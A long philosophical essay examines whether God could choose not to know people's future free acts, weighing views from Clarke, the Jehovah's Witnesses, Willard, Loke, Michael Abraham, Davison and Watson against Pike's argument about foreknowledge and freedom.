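The Scottish writer Andrew Michael Ramsay put the idea more generally. In his *Philosophical Principles of Natural and Revealed Religion*, published posthumously in 1748 and 1749, he held that God can choose whether to think about finite things. Past and present things are finite too, so Ramsay's God could presumably leave them unexamined as well. The Methodist theologian Richard Watson replied that God would have to know something about an event to have a reason not to know it.

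Adam Clarke, another Methodist, defends a similar view at length in *Acts 2*, a chapter of his commentary on the Bible. He defines omniscience as "the power to know all things", just as omnipotence is the power to do all things. Clarke says God could create millions of other solar systems, or destroy this one, but does neither because God doesn't think it proper. He asks why God should be less free in knowing than in acting, and concludes that an omniscient God is not obliged "to know all that he can know".

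Clarke thinks that God has made some things absolutely certain and left others for intelligent beings to decide, and that God knows the first as certain and the second as contingent. He wants to avoid the view that God has fixed everything in advance. On that view, he says, God would be the only one who ever really did anything, God would be the author of every sin, and nobody would deserve punishment.

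It isn't clear that Jones's freedom not to mow requires God to be ignorant of whether he will. Clarke quotes a Mr Bird, who observes that you can see a man walking and the sun shining at the same moment and be equally certain of both, although the man might not have walked and the sun had to shine. Similarly, God could know that Jones will mow and also know that he doesn't have to. Clarke calls this a good argument but prefers his own, on which God's knowledge is "absolutely free".

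He makes two other claims that fit badly with that freedom. One is that God *cannot* know as certain what God has made contingent, which sounds more like Swinburne's view than like a God who could know but chooses not to. The other is that God lives in the whole of time at once, in an "eternal Now" where nothing is future. A God who is already present on Saturday, while Jones is mowing, could hardly avoid knowing what Jones is doing.

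Dallas Willard's reasons have more to do with prayer. In *The Divine Conspiracy* (1998) he discusses the golden calf episode, in which God tells Moses that he will destroy the Israelites and Moses talks him out of it. Willard thinks that such prayers really do change what God does, and that God would be a lesser God if he could not change his mind. For that to happen, God can't have known all along what he would finally decide. So Willard needs God not to know God's own future acts, as well as Jones's, and the two are connected because God's response to a prayer depends on whether anybody prays.

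### Jehovah's Witnesses and the radio

Jehovah's Witnesses have made the idea an official teaching. *Foreknowledge, Foreordination*, an article in their Bible encyclopedia, describes God's use of foreknowledge as "selective and discretionary". Like Clarke, they argue by analogy with God's power. They say God's strength is perfect, but perfection doesn't require God to use all of it, and if God had, there would be no earth left. In the same way, God can foresee whatever God likes but needn't foresee everything. Their *Reasoning From the Scriptures* compares God to the owner of a radio, who can listen to the world news but hears it only after turning the radio on and choosing the station.

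The Witnesses' main argument is that God must have been sincere in offering Adam and Eve everlasting life if they obeyed. They say it is hypocritical and cruel to offer somebody a desirable thing on conditions that you know they can't meet, so God can't have known that the couple would fail. They add that if God had foreseen all the wickedness in history, God would have deliberately set it in motion with the words "Let us make man".

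You can know that someone *won't* meet a condition without knowing that they *can't*. You can sincerely invite a friend to dinner while being fairly sure she'll say no. But the Witnesses also hold that whatever God foreknows must happen, and if that is right, Adam and Eve couldn't have obeyed once God had foreseen that they wouldn't. The argument about sincerity therefore depends on something like Pike's conclusion. It also conflates foreknowledge with predestination, the view that God settles everyone's fate, because predestination is mostly what the Witnesses have in mind as the alternative.

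Jehovah's Witnesses have to explain how God can foretell as much as the Bible records while choosing not to look at most of the future. Often, they say, God foresees what a group will do without foreseeing what each member will do. For example, Jesus foretold judgment on the Pharisees as a class, but Paul, a Pharisee, became an apostle. God foresaw Israel's disobedience from inclinations the people already showed, much as you might foresee that a badly built house will fall down. For individuals such as Samson and John the Baptist, God foresaw the work they would do but not whether they would stay faithful. They also say that God takes little risk by not looking, since nothing people do could create a problem God can't solve.

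These explanations involve different powers. The radio comparison implies a broadcast already on the air. A 1974 article in the magazine *Awake!* says that God can read the genetic code of unborn children, and suggests that this is how God knew Esau would serve his twin, Jacob. In The Watchtower's *Questions From Readers* (2024), the Witnesses say that God doesn't need to "fast-forward" to the future, as though it had already happened in some form, and that God can decide what will happen and then make it happen.

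What God must refrain from doing to stay ignorant depends on how God foretells the future. If God foretells by deciding what will happen, God stays ignorant by not deciding, as Swinburne's God does, and there is nothing yet to know. If God foretells by reading genes and hearts, God stays ignorant either by not reading them or by not drawing the conclusion, and in the second case God already knows nearly everything needed to draw it. The radio analogy is the only one of these pictures that includes a truth about Jones's free choice that God could know but doesn't. The Witnesses don't choose between the pictures. They say in the 2024 article that God "can also choose not to know what will happen", but that the Bible leaves open how much God chooses to know, so that "we cannot be dogmatic".

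Jehovah's Witnesses cite two passages in Genesis as evidence that God doesn't foresee everything. Before destroying Sodom, God says he will find out whether its people are really as bad as he has heard, and at Babel he looks down to see what is going on. But in both passages God is investigating the present, so taken at face value they also imply that he sometimes doesn't know what people are doing now.

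### Whether a power to know is knowledge

Clarke and the Witnesses both reason that if an all-powerful God needn't do everything he can do, an all-knowing God needn't know everything he can know. The difficulty is that omnipotence is a power, which God would still have when he wasn't using it, but omniscience, on the standard definition, is not a power. Someone who could find out a truth but hasn't done so doesn't know it.

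Omniscience also differs from omnipotence in that a being could know every truth at once without contradiction. Truths never exclude each other. If it is true that Jones will mow, it isn't also true that he won't. But some possible acts do exclude each other, so even an omnipotent God has to leave some undone. God can't both destroy the solar system and preserve it, for example. Clarke's examples show that an unused power is no defect, but they don't show that omniscience is only a power.

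Omniscience can be defined as a power, as Clarke does. Bruce Langtry, an Australian philosopher, proposed a more careful definition in 2008, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Paraphrased, it says that God is omniscient if no defect or limitation in God's own cognitive capacities keeps God from knowing any true proposition. A God who could look at the future but chooses not to is omniscient by this definition. Swinburne's God may be too, if God can't know the future because causes can't work backwards, rather than because of some weakness in God.

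This definition seems too broad. A God who had never looked at anything, and didn't know that there was a world, would be omniscient as long as he could have looked. One could exclude this God by adding that God must have a good reason for any truth he leaves unknown. But then one couldn't tell whether God was omniscient without first judging his reasons.

Yujin Nagasawa, a philosopher of religion, has suggested something similar. According to the same encyclopedia entry, he thinks that a perfect being might have the greatest *consistent* combination of knowledge, power and goodness, and so might count as omniscient without knowing every truth, if knowing them all would reduce its power or goodness. The Witnesses could use this to argue that a God who knew who would refuse his offers couldn't make them sincerely, and would be less good. They would still have to show that sincerity requires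 ignorance, and the dinner invitation suggests that it doesn't.

It might be simpler for them to do what Tuggy recommended to Hasker and admit that their God doesn't know everything. The drawback is that people tend to think of knowledge as a perfection. Loke (2012), in *The Incarnation and Jesus’ Apparent Limitation in Knowledge*, argues that no state of knowledge, considered just as knowledge, is bad or even neutral, and that many people would no longer call a person divine if that person had lost such knowledge. The first claim seems right. But something can be good in itself and still worth going without, so a God who left a truth unknown for a good reason wouldn't necessarily be any worse for it.

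### Four ways of not knowing

"Choosing not to know" can mean several things. Suppose that a football fan has recorded a match to watch later, and wants to watch it without the score in mind. There are four conditions the fan might be in:

- *Never having known.* The fan has avoided the news all evening.
- *Forgetting.* The fan heard the score, but it has gone.
- *Blocking access.* The fan heard the score and still has it somewhere in memory, but something keeps it from coming to mind, even when a friend asks.
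- *Knowing without attending.* The fan knows the score perfectly well and is thinking about dinner.

Philosophers call knowledge occurrent when you have it in mind and dispositional when you have it but aren't thinking about it. Most of what anyone knows is dispositional. The philosopher Robert Audi, whom Loke quotes, compares a dispositional belief to something in a computer's memory that isn't on the screen.

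David Hunt, who rejects Pike's argument, proposed in 1995 that God's knowledge of the future might be dispositional, and that this could reconcile it with human freedom. God would still be omniscient in the standard sense, which doesn't require God to be thinking about what God knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it is hard to understand how a mind vast enough to be omniscient could be unaware of any part of what it knows. Aquinas thought that God sees all things together, not one after another. The analogy with power works rather well here, though. You can choose whether to use knowledge you already have, and perhaps God can decline to think about Jones just as God can decline to destroy the solar system.

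It is less clear that this would help Jones. Pike's argument doesn't require God to have been thinking about Jones eighty years before the mowing. A stored belief is still a belief, and Jones has no more power to falsify it just because God isn't thinking about it.

Hunt's proposal might work better with something weaker than a stored belief. Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs from mere dispositions to believe. Until now, you probably had no stored belief that there are fewer than nine hundred elephants in your kitchen, but you were disposed to form one as soon as the question came up. If God is only disposed to form the right belief about Jones, Jones has no past belief to falsify. But then God doesn't yet believe that Jones will mow, so on most accounts of knowledge God doesn't know it either and has only the power to know it. The proposal seems either to keep both God's knowledge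 and the threat to Jones's freedom or to lose both.

Loke works out a model of blocked access in more detail, for a different purpose. In Mark's gospel, Jesus says that only the Father knows the day or hour of his return, and that even the Son does not. If Jesus is divine and God is omniscient, Jesus ought to know. Some philosophers answer that Jesus had two minds and only the human one was ignorant. Loke objects that a single self would then be aware both of being aware of the date and of being unaware of it, which looks to him like two selves.

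He proposes instead that Jesus had one consciousness, and that his knowledge of all truths lay in his preconscious, the part of the mind whose contents we can become aware of by attending to them. The obvious objection is that the date should have come to mind as soon as somebody asked about it. Americans who are asked to name the first president usually think of George Washington whether they want to or not. Loke answers that Jesus used his divine power to prevent this. Jesus could have retrieved the date at any time but chose not to, to share the human experience of limited awareness. Loke borrows a comparison with the world's fastest sprinter running a three-legged race, who could untie his leg whenever he liked but isn't pretending when he struggles.

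Loke also thinks that the Greek verb in Mark can mean "be aware", and that Jesus was therefore telling the truth when he said he didn't know the date. The translation may be possible, but it makes one verb cover two very different conditions, since the same sentence also applies it to the angels, who presumably didn't have the date stored anywhere.

Loke's model is meant to keep Jesus omniscient throughout, so it shows how someone might know a thing and honestly be unaware of it, but it can't show how someone who could know a thing might not know it. The Or HaChaim's God seems to be in the same position, having acquired the knowledge and then ignored it. If so, the wicked still have their excuse, since they can say that God knew all along and only refused to think about it.

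C. Stephen Evans, an American philosopher whom Loke criticizes, thinks becoming human required a real loss. Evans says that if the Son could have taken back his powers at any moment, he was only leaving them unused and hadn't emptied himself of them. Evans compares the decision to agreeing to a brain operation that will limit how well one can think. The Son would in some sense "forget" what he had known, and he couldn't use his omnipotence to recover it because he would have given that up too.

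William Lane Craig and J. P. Moreland see a dilemma for views of this kind. If Jesus kept the power to regain his omnipotence, he never stopped being omnipotent. If he didn't keep it, it is hard to see how the loss could have been temporary. The first half of the dilemma is convincing about power but doesn't apply to knowledge. Someone who can become omnipotent at will is already omnipotent, but an agent can be completely ignorant of something, such as the score of a game, while being free to look it up at any moment. Ignorance therefore doesn't require an irreversible operation like the one Evans describes, though such an operation might make it last.

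Forgetting has problems of its own. *God's Foreknowledge*, a master's thesis (Salt 2022), asks how much God would have to forget. If God forgot everything, God would be like an engineer who designs an intricate device and then has to learn how it works by watching it. If God were to forget only people's future free actions, the forgetting would have to extend to anything that reveals them. For example, a God who remembers that Jones's neighbour will admire the freshly cut grass on Sunday can infer that Jones will mow the lawn on Saturday.

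Forgetting does leave God truly ignorant, but it comes too late to answer Pike. If God believed at the beginning of the world that Jones would mow, and forgot it a moment later, Pike's argument works just as well with that earlier date.

Only a God who has never known what Jones will do is both truly ignorant and out of reach of Pike's argument. The God in the Witnesses' radio comparison fits this description if he has never switched the radio on, and Willard's God probably does too. Such a God must have refrained from the beginning, because a single look would create the past belief that Pike's argument needs. There would still be a truth about what Jones will do on Saturday, and Rhoda and Abraham both think that this would be enough to bind Jones, whether or not anyone ever looked.

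## What people gain if they are not foreseen

Even if God has never looked to see whether Jones will mow on Saturday, Jones may be no freer than if God had looked. If God could look on Friday and would infallibly see Jones mowing, then something seems to have settled by Friday that Jones will mow.

### An unread book

Written out, the objection runs:

1. If God looked on Friday, God would see Jones mowing on Saturday, and could not be mistaken.
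2. Looking only reveals what is there. It doesn't make Jones mow.
3. So on Friday, whether or not God looks, it is already settled that Jones will mow.
4. On Saturday, Jones has no power over what was already settled on Friday.
5. So Jones can't leave the lawn alone, and God's not looking gives him no freedom that he would otherwise lack.

In *The Question of Divine Foreknowledge and Free Will 1*, Michael Abraham uses a version of this argument against the Or HaChaim's view that God hides people's future sins from himself. He borrows a story from the American philosopher Richard Taylor, in which Osmo, a teacher in the Midwest, finds a library book about his own life. It is accurate in every detail, including the moment he finds it. The later pages describe his death in a plane crash, and he dies that way despite his efforts to avoid it. Abraham thinks Osmo would have been just as doomed if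 he had never seen the book. On this view, people cannot choose freely if the information already exists, whether or not anybody has it and however it came to exist.

Some of Abraham's readers objected that information doesn't cause anything, and one of them, Ariel, asked for the causal chain from the book to what Osmo does. Another reader answered that if Osmo has no chance of departing from the book, the book must be a cause. That doesn't follow, since an accurate report of last week's match can't differ from the score either, yet it didn't cause the score. But Abraham doesn't need the book to cause the crash, just as Pike doesn't need God's belief to cause the mowing. Both argue that something a person can't alter already guarantees what the person will do.

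Abraham makes a more damaging admission in a footnote. He says that if Osmo had not gone into the library, that passage of the book would have had to be different. If so, the book's contents depend on what Osmo does, and a defender of freedom can say the same about the crash. Abraham could reply that the book is already on the shelf with this ending, and that nothing Osmo does tomorrow will change the text.

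This is a good reply as long as a written record exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar object imagined by Peter van Inwagen, a stone slab inscribed with the exact time at which he will answer his phone one day in 2034. The slab and the book exist before the act, as does the belief of Pike's God. A God who has never looked has no such belief and needn't have written anything down. Abraham himself, in *The Question of Knowledge and Choice 2*, distinguishes between a statement's being true and there being information about what it describes. It might be true on Friday that Jones will mow, although nothing that exists on Friday records it.

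Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how God would look. If God would find out by reading Jones's heart or genes, and could not go wrong, then Jones's condition on Friday already guarantees that he will mow, so he lacks libertarian freedom whether or not anyone reads it. If God would instead see Saturday directly, through what the encyclopedia calls a "time telescope", then nothing on Friday has to determine what Jones will do, and step 3 means only that "Jones will mow" is already true. The Or HaChaim can't easily use this second account, because he says that the knowledge still "exists in itself" when God chooses not to consult it.

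Abraham's charitable reading in the third column of the series, on which there is no book until people choose, avoids this difficulty. But on that reading God could not have made free people and also known what they would do, and some believers will think that this makes God less than omnipotent. Abraham answers that the literal reading limits God in the same way, since a God who has to hide people's sins from himself to keep them free can't combine their freedom with his foreknowledge either.

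The charitable reading seems fair, but it loses most of what was distinctive about the proposal. If no information about free acts exists beforehand, God had nothing to avoid looking at, and can't have foreseen the deeds of the righteous while ignoring those of the wicked. Abraham also has doubts about the claim that led him to the proposal, that foreknowledge and freedom conflict. He mentions that readers had raised serious reservations about it, and that he had felt them himself for some time.

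### What a belief might add

Willard needs the truth about Saturday to leave Jones free as long as God doesn't believe it. The usual reason for thinking it does is that this truth depends on what Jones will do. The claim that Jones will mow is true on Friday only because he is going to mow, and it would have been false if he were going to stay indoors. If so, step 4 of the objection fails, because Jones has some say in what was true on Friday.

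However, God's belief seems to depend on Jones in the same way. Origen, a third-century Christian theologian, wrote that God knows events because they are going to happen, not the other way around. The philosopher Trenton Merricks revived the idea in 2009, and its defenders conclude that a past belief which depends on what Jones does can't stop him from doing otherwise. William Lane Craig, in *Divine foreknowledge and Newcomb's paradox*, likewise holds that our decisions determine what God believed about them, without any objectionable backward causation. If they are right, Jones was free all along, even if God foresaw what he would do. As Craig and Hunt (2013) put it in *Perils of the Open Road*, denying foreknowledge doesn't secure "a freedom that was not otherwise in jeopardy".

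Not looking at the future helps Jones only if God's belief about what he will do can take away a freedom that the corresponding truth leaves intact. If the truth already makes Jones unfree, even when God doesn't know it, God can't free him by not looking. If the truth leaves him free because it depends on what he does, God's belief may leave him free too, in which case God has no need to avoid looking.

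There is some reason to think that God's past beliefs would limit what you can do now. A belief is a state that someone was in at a particular time, and according to the encyclopedia, God's past beliefs seem about as firmly past as an explosion last week. The philosopher Patrick Todd imagines God punishing you yesterday for something you will do tomorrow. The punishment depends on the act just as a belief would, but you have already suffered it, so it is hard to see how you could still avoid the act.

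The encyclopedia also describes a bank alarm whose signal travels back in time, so that the police set out some minutes before the teller presses the button. Once they are on their way, it seems that the teller could leave the button alone only if the system had malfunctioned, and God's way of forming beliefs can't malfunction. If somebody had switched off the receiver at the police station, nobody would have set out, and the teller's choice would look open again, although it would still be true that she was going to press the button. This is about the best case for Willard's God.

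Not everyone will find this argument persuasive. Philip Swenson and Andrew Law hold that the things beyond our control are those that don't depend on what we do, and that some of the past may depend on what we do. On their view, the teller can refrain from pressing the button even when the police are on their way, and if she did, they would never have set out. Craig thinks that the problem of foreknowledge reduces to the older problem of whether truths about the future bind us. Hunt thinks that a belief about the future adds a further problem, and a defender of not looking needs him to be right about this. But Hunt also thinks that foreknowledge leaves people free, because it neither causes nor explains what they do.

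God could protect Jones's freedom by declining to look at the future, but only if an unusual combination of three views is true. First, truths about free acts exist before the acts and leave them free. Second, a past belief about what Jones will do takes away his freedom, even though the belief depends on what he does. Third, Jones's mowing on Saturday can explain a belief that God has on Friday. Swinburne tried to prove this impossible, and if it is, God can't look at the future in the first place. These views don't contradict each other. But people who accept the first usually do so because the truth depends on the act, and since the belief also depends on the act, they have a reason to doubt the second.

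The combination also implies, oddly, that if God's looking would make the mowing unfree, God can never learn beforehand that Jones will *freely* mow, because looking would make that false. God can therefore decline to learn only that Jones will mow, not that he will mow freely.

### Privacy from God

Even people who are perfectly free might not want anyone to foresee what they do. In "God and Privacy" (1992), the philosophers Margaret Falls-Corbitt and F. Michael McLain assume that God gives people libertarian freedom, and argue that God also refrains from knowing certain things about them. They say we respect people by letting their own choices largely determine what happens to them, so we have at least some obligation not to find out what someone doesn't want us to know. They think God meets this obligation by letting us choose whether and when to reveal ourselves. In *Privacy and Control*,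 Davison (1997) quotes their argument at length and disagrees with nearly all of it.

Privacy requires much more ignorance than freedom does. Pike's argument gives God a reason not to know what Jones will do on Saturday, but Jones's privacy also covers what he is thinking now and what he did last year. Swinburne's God knows everything about the past and present, so Jones has almost no privacy from him.

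Davison doubts that God could be ignorant of such things. People can avoid learning something by not being there when it happens. But traditional theists believe that God keeps everything in existence from moment to moment and cooperates in whatever it does, so God is present everywhere. It is hard to see how such a God could fail to know what Jones is thinking. This argument is much weaker for the future, because unless God is outside time, God is not yet keeping anything in existence on Saturday. Davison sets this problem aside.

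Davison's definition of a violation of privacy is more helpful to the case for a God who declines to look, though he doesn't use it that way. Roughly, you violate someone's privacy if you deliberately come to have a justified belief about their private affairs without their consent. If somebody puts a page from a colleague's confidential file on your desk by mistake and you take in its contents, your colleague has lost some privacy but you haven't violated it. By this standard, a God who knows everything by nature, without doing anything to find out, doesn't violate anyone's privacy. A God who has to tune in, like the radio owner in the Jehovah's Witnesses' analogy, would violate it whenever he deliberately tuned in to something private without consent, so he has a reason not to look that an automatically omniscient God lacks.

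The power to look does not by itself violate someone's privacy. Davison imagines leaving a briefcase at your house. You ask him over the phone what is in it, and he tells you. You would have opened it if he had refused, so he couldn't have kept the contents from you, but his privacy is intact. Davison uses this example to show that privacy isn't the same as control over information. It also implies that a God who could look at any time, but doesn't, has done Jones no wrong.

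Falls-Corbitt and McLain also argue that people need privacy from God to become what God wants them to be. Human intimacy, for instance, grows as people choose what to tell each other. They say that if we can only confess to God what God already knows, intimacy with God only distantly resembles human intimacy. Davison replies that parents who have found out what a child did often ask about it anyway, to give the child a chance to admit it. He also quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought that God always knows us completely, as God knows cabbages, but that we can consent to this and so be known as persons.

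A child can own up to something their parents already know, as long as the parents wait for the child to speak. Breaking news is possible only if the listener hasn't heard it, but Davison says nobody has shown that intimacy depends on breaking news. The intimacy of old couples who can finish each other's stories suggests that he is right, although they mostly learned those stories from each other.

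Davison is less convincing about trust. Falls-Corbitt and McLain say that if God observes our every thought, we can never learn that God has trusted us. Davison answers that trusting people means giving up control over what they do, which is possible even if you know what they will do. He says he could trust his five-year-old nephew not to eat some candy while knowing that the boy would eat it, and could truthfully tell him afterwards, "I trusted you, but you let me down." That sounds wrong, because an uncle who knew the boy would eat the candy was never counting on him and can hardly have been let down. But if he knew that the boy would leave it alone, he could count on him completely. So the only people a foreknowing God could not count on are those who are going to fail. Even they would still have the chance to do better, which is probably what a child learns from, and the uncle can give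 the boy that chance just by leaving him alone with the candy.

Falls-Corbitt and McLain also think that independent moral thinkers must explore repugnant ideas, and that people will do so more easily if they conceive of God as "listening only when asked". Davison points out that people have explored such ideas, and even adopted them, while believing that God was listening. People's belief that God isn't listening is what would make this easier, since God's actual ignorance wouldn't help someone who didn't know about it. Believing that God doesn't punish thoughts might help just as much. Falls-Corbitt and McLain fear that people who believe God shares their thoughts won't feel fully responsible for them, but Davison thinks an audience would make most of us feel more responsible.

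*Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state* (2017) accepts that God constantly observes people, which seems to violate their right to privacy, and defends the observation.

### "Now I know"

In Genesis 22, God tests the patriarch Abraham by telling him to sacrifice his son Isaac. Once Isaac is on the altar, a voice from heaven calls the sacrifice off, saying "now I know that you are someone who fears God". Open theists cite this as a case of God learning something. In *"Now I know" and Divine Omniscience*, the biblical scholar James Kugel explains that the story troubled ancient interpreters because they assumed God knew how the test would turn out, so they wondered why God would put Abraham through it.

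One answer was that God wanted to convince somebody else. In Jubilees, a retelling of Genesis from about 200 BCE, a hostile angel questions Abraham's loyalty. Interpreters thought that God agreed to the test because God knew that Abraham would pass. They explained "now I know" in two ways. The Hebrew verb means "I have made known" if its vowels are changed slightly. Alternatively, the speaker was perhaps the angel who delivered the message, and the angel had just found out.

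A test requires God to be ignorant of its outcome only if it is meant to inform God. God could foresee the outcome of a test meant to benefit an audience, or of one meant to give Abraham the chance to do something he had only been capable of.

Foreknowledge wouldn't have spared Abraham the ordeal of binding Isaac, because God can foresee the result of a test only if the test is going to take place. To skip the test, God would have had to know what Abraham *would* do if tested, which is the kind of knowledge Molina attributed to God. A God who could have known this but chose not to, and then made a man tie up his son to find out, would be much harder to defend than a God who had no other way of learning it. So anyone who takes the words "now I know" (Genesis 22:12) at face value has a reason to prefer a God who made an unforeseeable future to one who chose not to know what would happen.

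Isaiah Horowitz, a rabbi of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries known as the Shlah, proposed a compromise that Michael Abraham discusses in his third column. The Shlah distinguished between what is "worthy" to happen, meaning what one should expect given how things are now, and what is "established" because somebody has chosen it. On this view, God knew before the test that the patriarch Abraham was likely to obey, as an excellent psychologist might, and learned from the test that he did. God could therefore say "now I know" sincerely, but a God who was already nearly certain had little to gain from the test.

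Like the Jehovah's Witnesses, the open theist John Sanders doubts that God can sincerely make a conditional promise if he knows people won't meet the condition. Hunt replies with a case in which God tells a nation that he will spare it if it repents and destroy it if it doesn't. Even if God knows that it won't repent, both statements are true, he wants the nation to be spared, and hearing them gives people a reason to repent. Hunt adds that God is wise not to reveal the outcome, because people who heard it would be tempted to think there was no point in trying. So God can know the outcome, as long as he doesn't tell the nation.

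That seems right about promises, but it doesn't cover every kind of response. God can't be surprised by something he foresaw, and a God who changes his mind when people pray, like Willard's, can't have foreseen his own final decision. But a God who didn't need to change his mind could have foreseen the prayer and weighed it long before anyone prayed.

### Being managed on a forecast

People may also fear a forecast because of what the forecaster will do with it. In Exodus 2, Moses looks around, sees "that there was no man", and kills an Egyptian. According to a midrash quoted by the medieval commentator Rashi, Moses saw that no descendant of the Egyptian would convert. Michael Abraham points out that Moses can't have been looking at the actual future, since killing the man would ensure that he had no more descendants. Moses must have been asking who would descend from the man if he let him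 live, and judging by what the man was like at the time.

As Pinnock noted, it is too late to change what one already foreknows, so God can't use the knowledge that Jones will mow to stop him. God could still arrange other things around the mowing, or punish Jones for it in advance, as in Todd's example. To stop Jones, God needs a conditional forecast, such as that Jones will mow if nobody interferes, and this forecast doesn't have to be infallible. Swinburne's God, who can predict nearly everything people do, could manage them very effectively, so a person who objects to being managed gains little from God's lack of infallible foreknowledge.

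It would help people if God did not use the forecasts. Davison thinks God already respects people in much this way, typically by not interfering with their choices and not telling others the intimate details of their lives. Among human beings, there is a case for preferring ignorance to restraint, since an official who has no file on you can't misuse it. But people don't need God's ignorance as a safeguard, because a perfectly good God wouldn't misuse the knowledge.

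Restraint alone can't free people from a forecaster who knowingly settles what they do, however good that forecaster is. Suppose God controls the weather and knows that Jones will mow on Saturday if it is dry and will stay in and read if it rains. God could choose the weather for the sake of the local farmers, without considering Jones, and then God wouldn't be steering him. But God would still know that sending rain keeps Jones indoors and that leaving the sky clear sends him out to mow. A God who knows what people would do in every situation can't avoid knowingly settling which of those things they do, because even leaving everything alone has a result that God knows. If Jones wants nobody to have that position over him, God has to lack the conditional knowledge, because restraint in using it isn't enough.

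## Choosing what to leave unknown without first knowing it

A God who declines to look at part of the future has to decide which part. Watson, in *Theological Institutes*, argued that God could not decide this without already knowing something about it. Watson was an English Methodist writing in the 1820s, and according to the biblical scholar Ben Witherington his work had great influence on American Methodists. His target was Ramsay's claim that God chooses which finite things to think about. The argument has four steps:

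1. If God chooses to know some things and not others, God has a reason for refusing the ones he leaves out.
2. That reason can only come from the nature and circumstances of those things.
3. To have the reason, God must know something about their nature and circumstances.
4. So God already has partial knowledge of the things he refuses to know.

Watson calls the doctrine "somewhat contradictory", and that qualified judgment seems about right. Someone can know part of a thing without knowing the part they refuse to learn. Expectant parents who ask the sonographer not to tell them the baby's sex know a good deal about the baby, and they can specify the fact they don't want by naming the question it answers. In the same way, God can choose not to know whether Jones will mow, as long as God knows the question but not the answer.

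Refusing to know something is contradictory if the reason for refusing depends on the answer, so a refusal has to cover both possible answers. Parents who said "tell us only if it's a girl" would learn from the sonographer's silence that it was a boy. The Or HaChaim's God has the same problem, because he foresees good deeds but not sins. He would have to look at each deed to sort them, and even if he could avoid that, he could infer the sins from the gaps in what he foresaw. If Jones must either take a bribe or refuse it, and God foresees every good deed but no refusal, then God can infer that Jones will take the bribe. Government agencies avoid this problem when they "neither confirm nor deny" a story, provided they say the same thing when they have nothing to hide.

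### Naming the question

In *Simple Foreknowledge is Useless for Providence*, Sanders turns Watson's worry into a dilemma for Hunt's idea that God might consult some of his foreknowledge while keeping the rest out of mind. Sanders says that if God chooses which events to block out, he needs some awareness of all of them first. If God blocks them out at random, he has to govern the world with whatever he happens to see.

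This overlooks that God could choose what to leave unknown by question. Hasker (2024), in *Et Tu, Zimmerman?*, discusses an example from Dean Zimmerman, another open theist, in which God tests Adam and Eve at the same moment in distant parts of the garden. God looks ahead to see how Adam responds, but not how Eve does, and uses what he learns to decide what kind of fruit to offer her. Hasker asks in passing how God would decide which segment of the future to look at. In this example, God is setting both tests, so he knows there are two questions and can pick one.

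Choosing what to leave unknown is much harder when the question arises only because of other people's free acts. "Whether Jones will mow on Saturday" presupposes that Jones will exist and have a lawn, and Jones exists only because his parents met, and their parents before them. A God deciding before creation what to leave unknown could not single out Jones's mowing without foreknowing a great many earlier free acts. He could wait until Jones existed and had a lawn, but then he would have to keep making such choices, one question at a time, for as long as there were people.

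God can avoid this by choosing to leave a whole class of things unknown, such as all free acts. That rule doesn't name anybody, and God could adopt it without knowing whether there would ever be any free acts. Watson's wording covers such a rule, since he speaks of God refusing to know "any class of things or events", but his argument has little force against it. God's reason for the rule would come from what freedom is, and God can understand that without knowing what anyone will freely do.

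The rule is harder to apply than to adopt. An editor who wants to judge manuscripts without knowing who wrote them can have an assistant remove the names, but the assistant sees them, and God has no assistant. If God learns about the future by working it out from present causes, he follows the rule automatically, because no such calculation reaches a free act. But then he has no knowledge to decline, which was also true of Swinburne's God. If God sees the future directly, he has to choose where to look, and free acts are mixed in with other events. He could safely look at a planet where nobody will ever live. But he could infer the mowing from Sunday's freshly cut grass, so the rule has to cover the effects of free acts as well.

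Those effects spread a long way. Hasker and Hunt have argued about Dunkirk, where British and French troops surrounded by the Germans in 1940 escaped by sea. Hunt suggests that a God who foresaw the encirclement could have helped by spoiling a delivery of sausages to give German airmen food poisoning. Hasker replies that spoiling sausages give off gas and heat, and nobody can guarantee that these won't alter some detail of the encirclement that God foresaw. God's decision would then depend on an event that depended on the decision. Hasker's concern is this circularity, but the same physics applies to anything people freely do, so a God who avoided every trace of free acts could foresee hardly anything on earth once free creatures appeared.

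God might do better by knowing things only under a general description. Hasker defends this kind of knowledge in a footnote answering David Alexander, a critic of open theism. Open theists say that God foreknows whatever present causes make certain. Alexander points out that such events will have free acts somewhere among their causes, and he thinks that an event with different causes would have been a different event. He concludes that if God knows the event, God can tell which free acts led to it. Hasker answers that God knows *that* an event of a certain kind will happen, but doesn't know the particular event, which doesn't exist yet. For example, God might know that a river will flood in April whatever anybody does, without learning anything from this about who will build a dam upstream. Hasker's answer seems right if God works out the future from present causes, but a God who looked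 directly at April would see the particular flood, including the broken dam.

### Peter's denial

If God leaves all free acts unknown, he can't have foretold any of them. Watson thinks this is a decisive objection, because the Bible contains predictions of acts for which God held people responsible. One of his examples is Cyrus's capture of Babylon during a midnight revel, when the Babylonians had left the gates open. Watson says that if foreknowledge left these people free, it is no harder to reconcile with freedom in any other case, and God has no need to refuse it. Anyone who thinks foreknowledge took away their freedom has to explain why they deserved blame.

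The prediction of Peter's denial is more specific. On the night of his arrest, Jesus tells Peter that before the cock crows Peter will deny him three times. Peter insists that he won't, and then does. A defender of selective foreknowledge could say that God made an exception and looked. God could choose this exception without already knowing the answer, since the question "Will Peter stand by Jesus tonight?" doesn't contain it. But Watson's dilemma applies to the exception. Jehovah's Witnesses have more exceptions to explain, because they list Cyrus, Judas and the Pharaoh of the Exodus among the individuals whom God's forecasts involved.

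ReKnew's *How do you respond to Matthew 26:36?* (2008), a page from Gregory Boyd's website, keeps the rule by arguing that Peter's denial of Jesus was not free. Anyone who knew Peter's character perfectly could have predicted with certainty that he would act like a coward in certain circumstances. On this account, Peter could not have refrained by then, but he was still responsible because his earlier free choices had made him that way. An obvious objection is that Peter had drawn a sword and cut off a man's ear a few hours earlier. The page answers that Jesus was still beside him then, and that Peter expected a military messiah who would never let himself be captured. Swinburne argues more generally that Scripture implies that God foreknew some human actions, but that no Christian doctrine holds that every intentional action is free.

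This explains Peter's cowardice better than it explains why he denied Jesus exactly three times. For that to happen, people had to challenge him three times before dawn, and those people had choices of their own. According to Boyd's page, God would have needed to intervene little, if at all, to ensure that three people recognised Peter, since the disciples were public figures. That makes it likely that somebody would question him, but to be certain that people would do so exactly three times, God would have had to control what the questioners did, and then they weren't free either.

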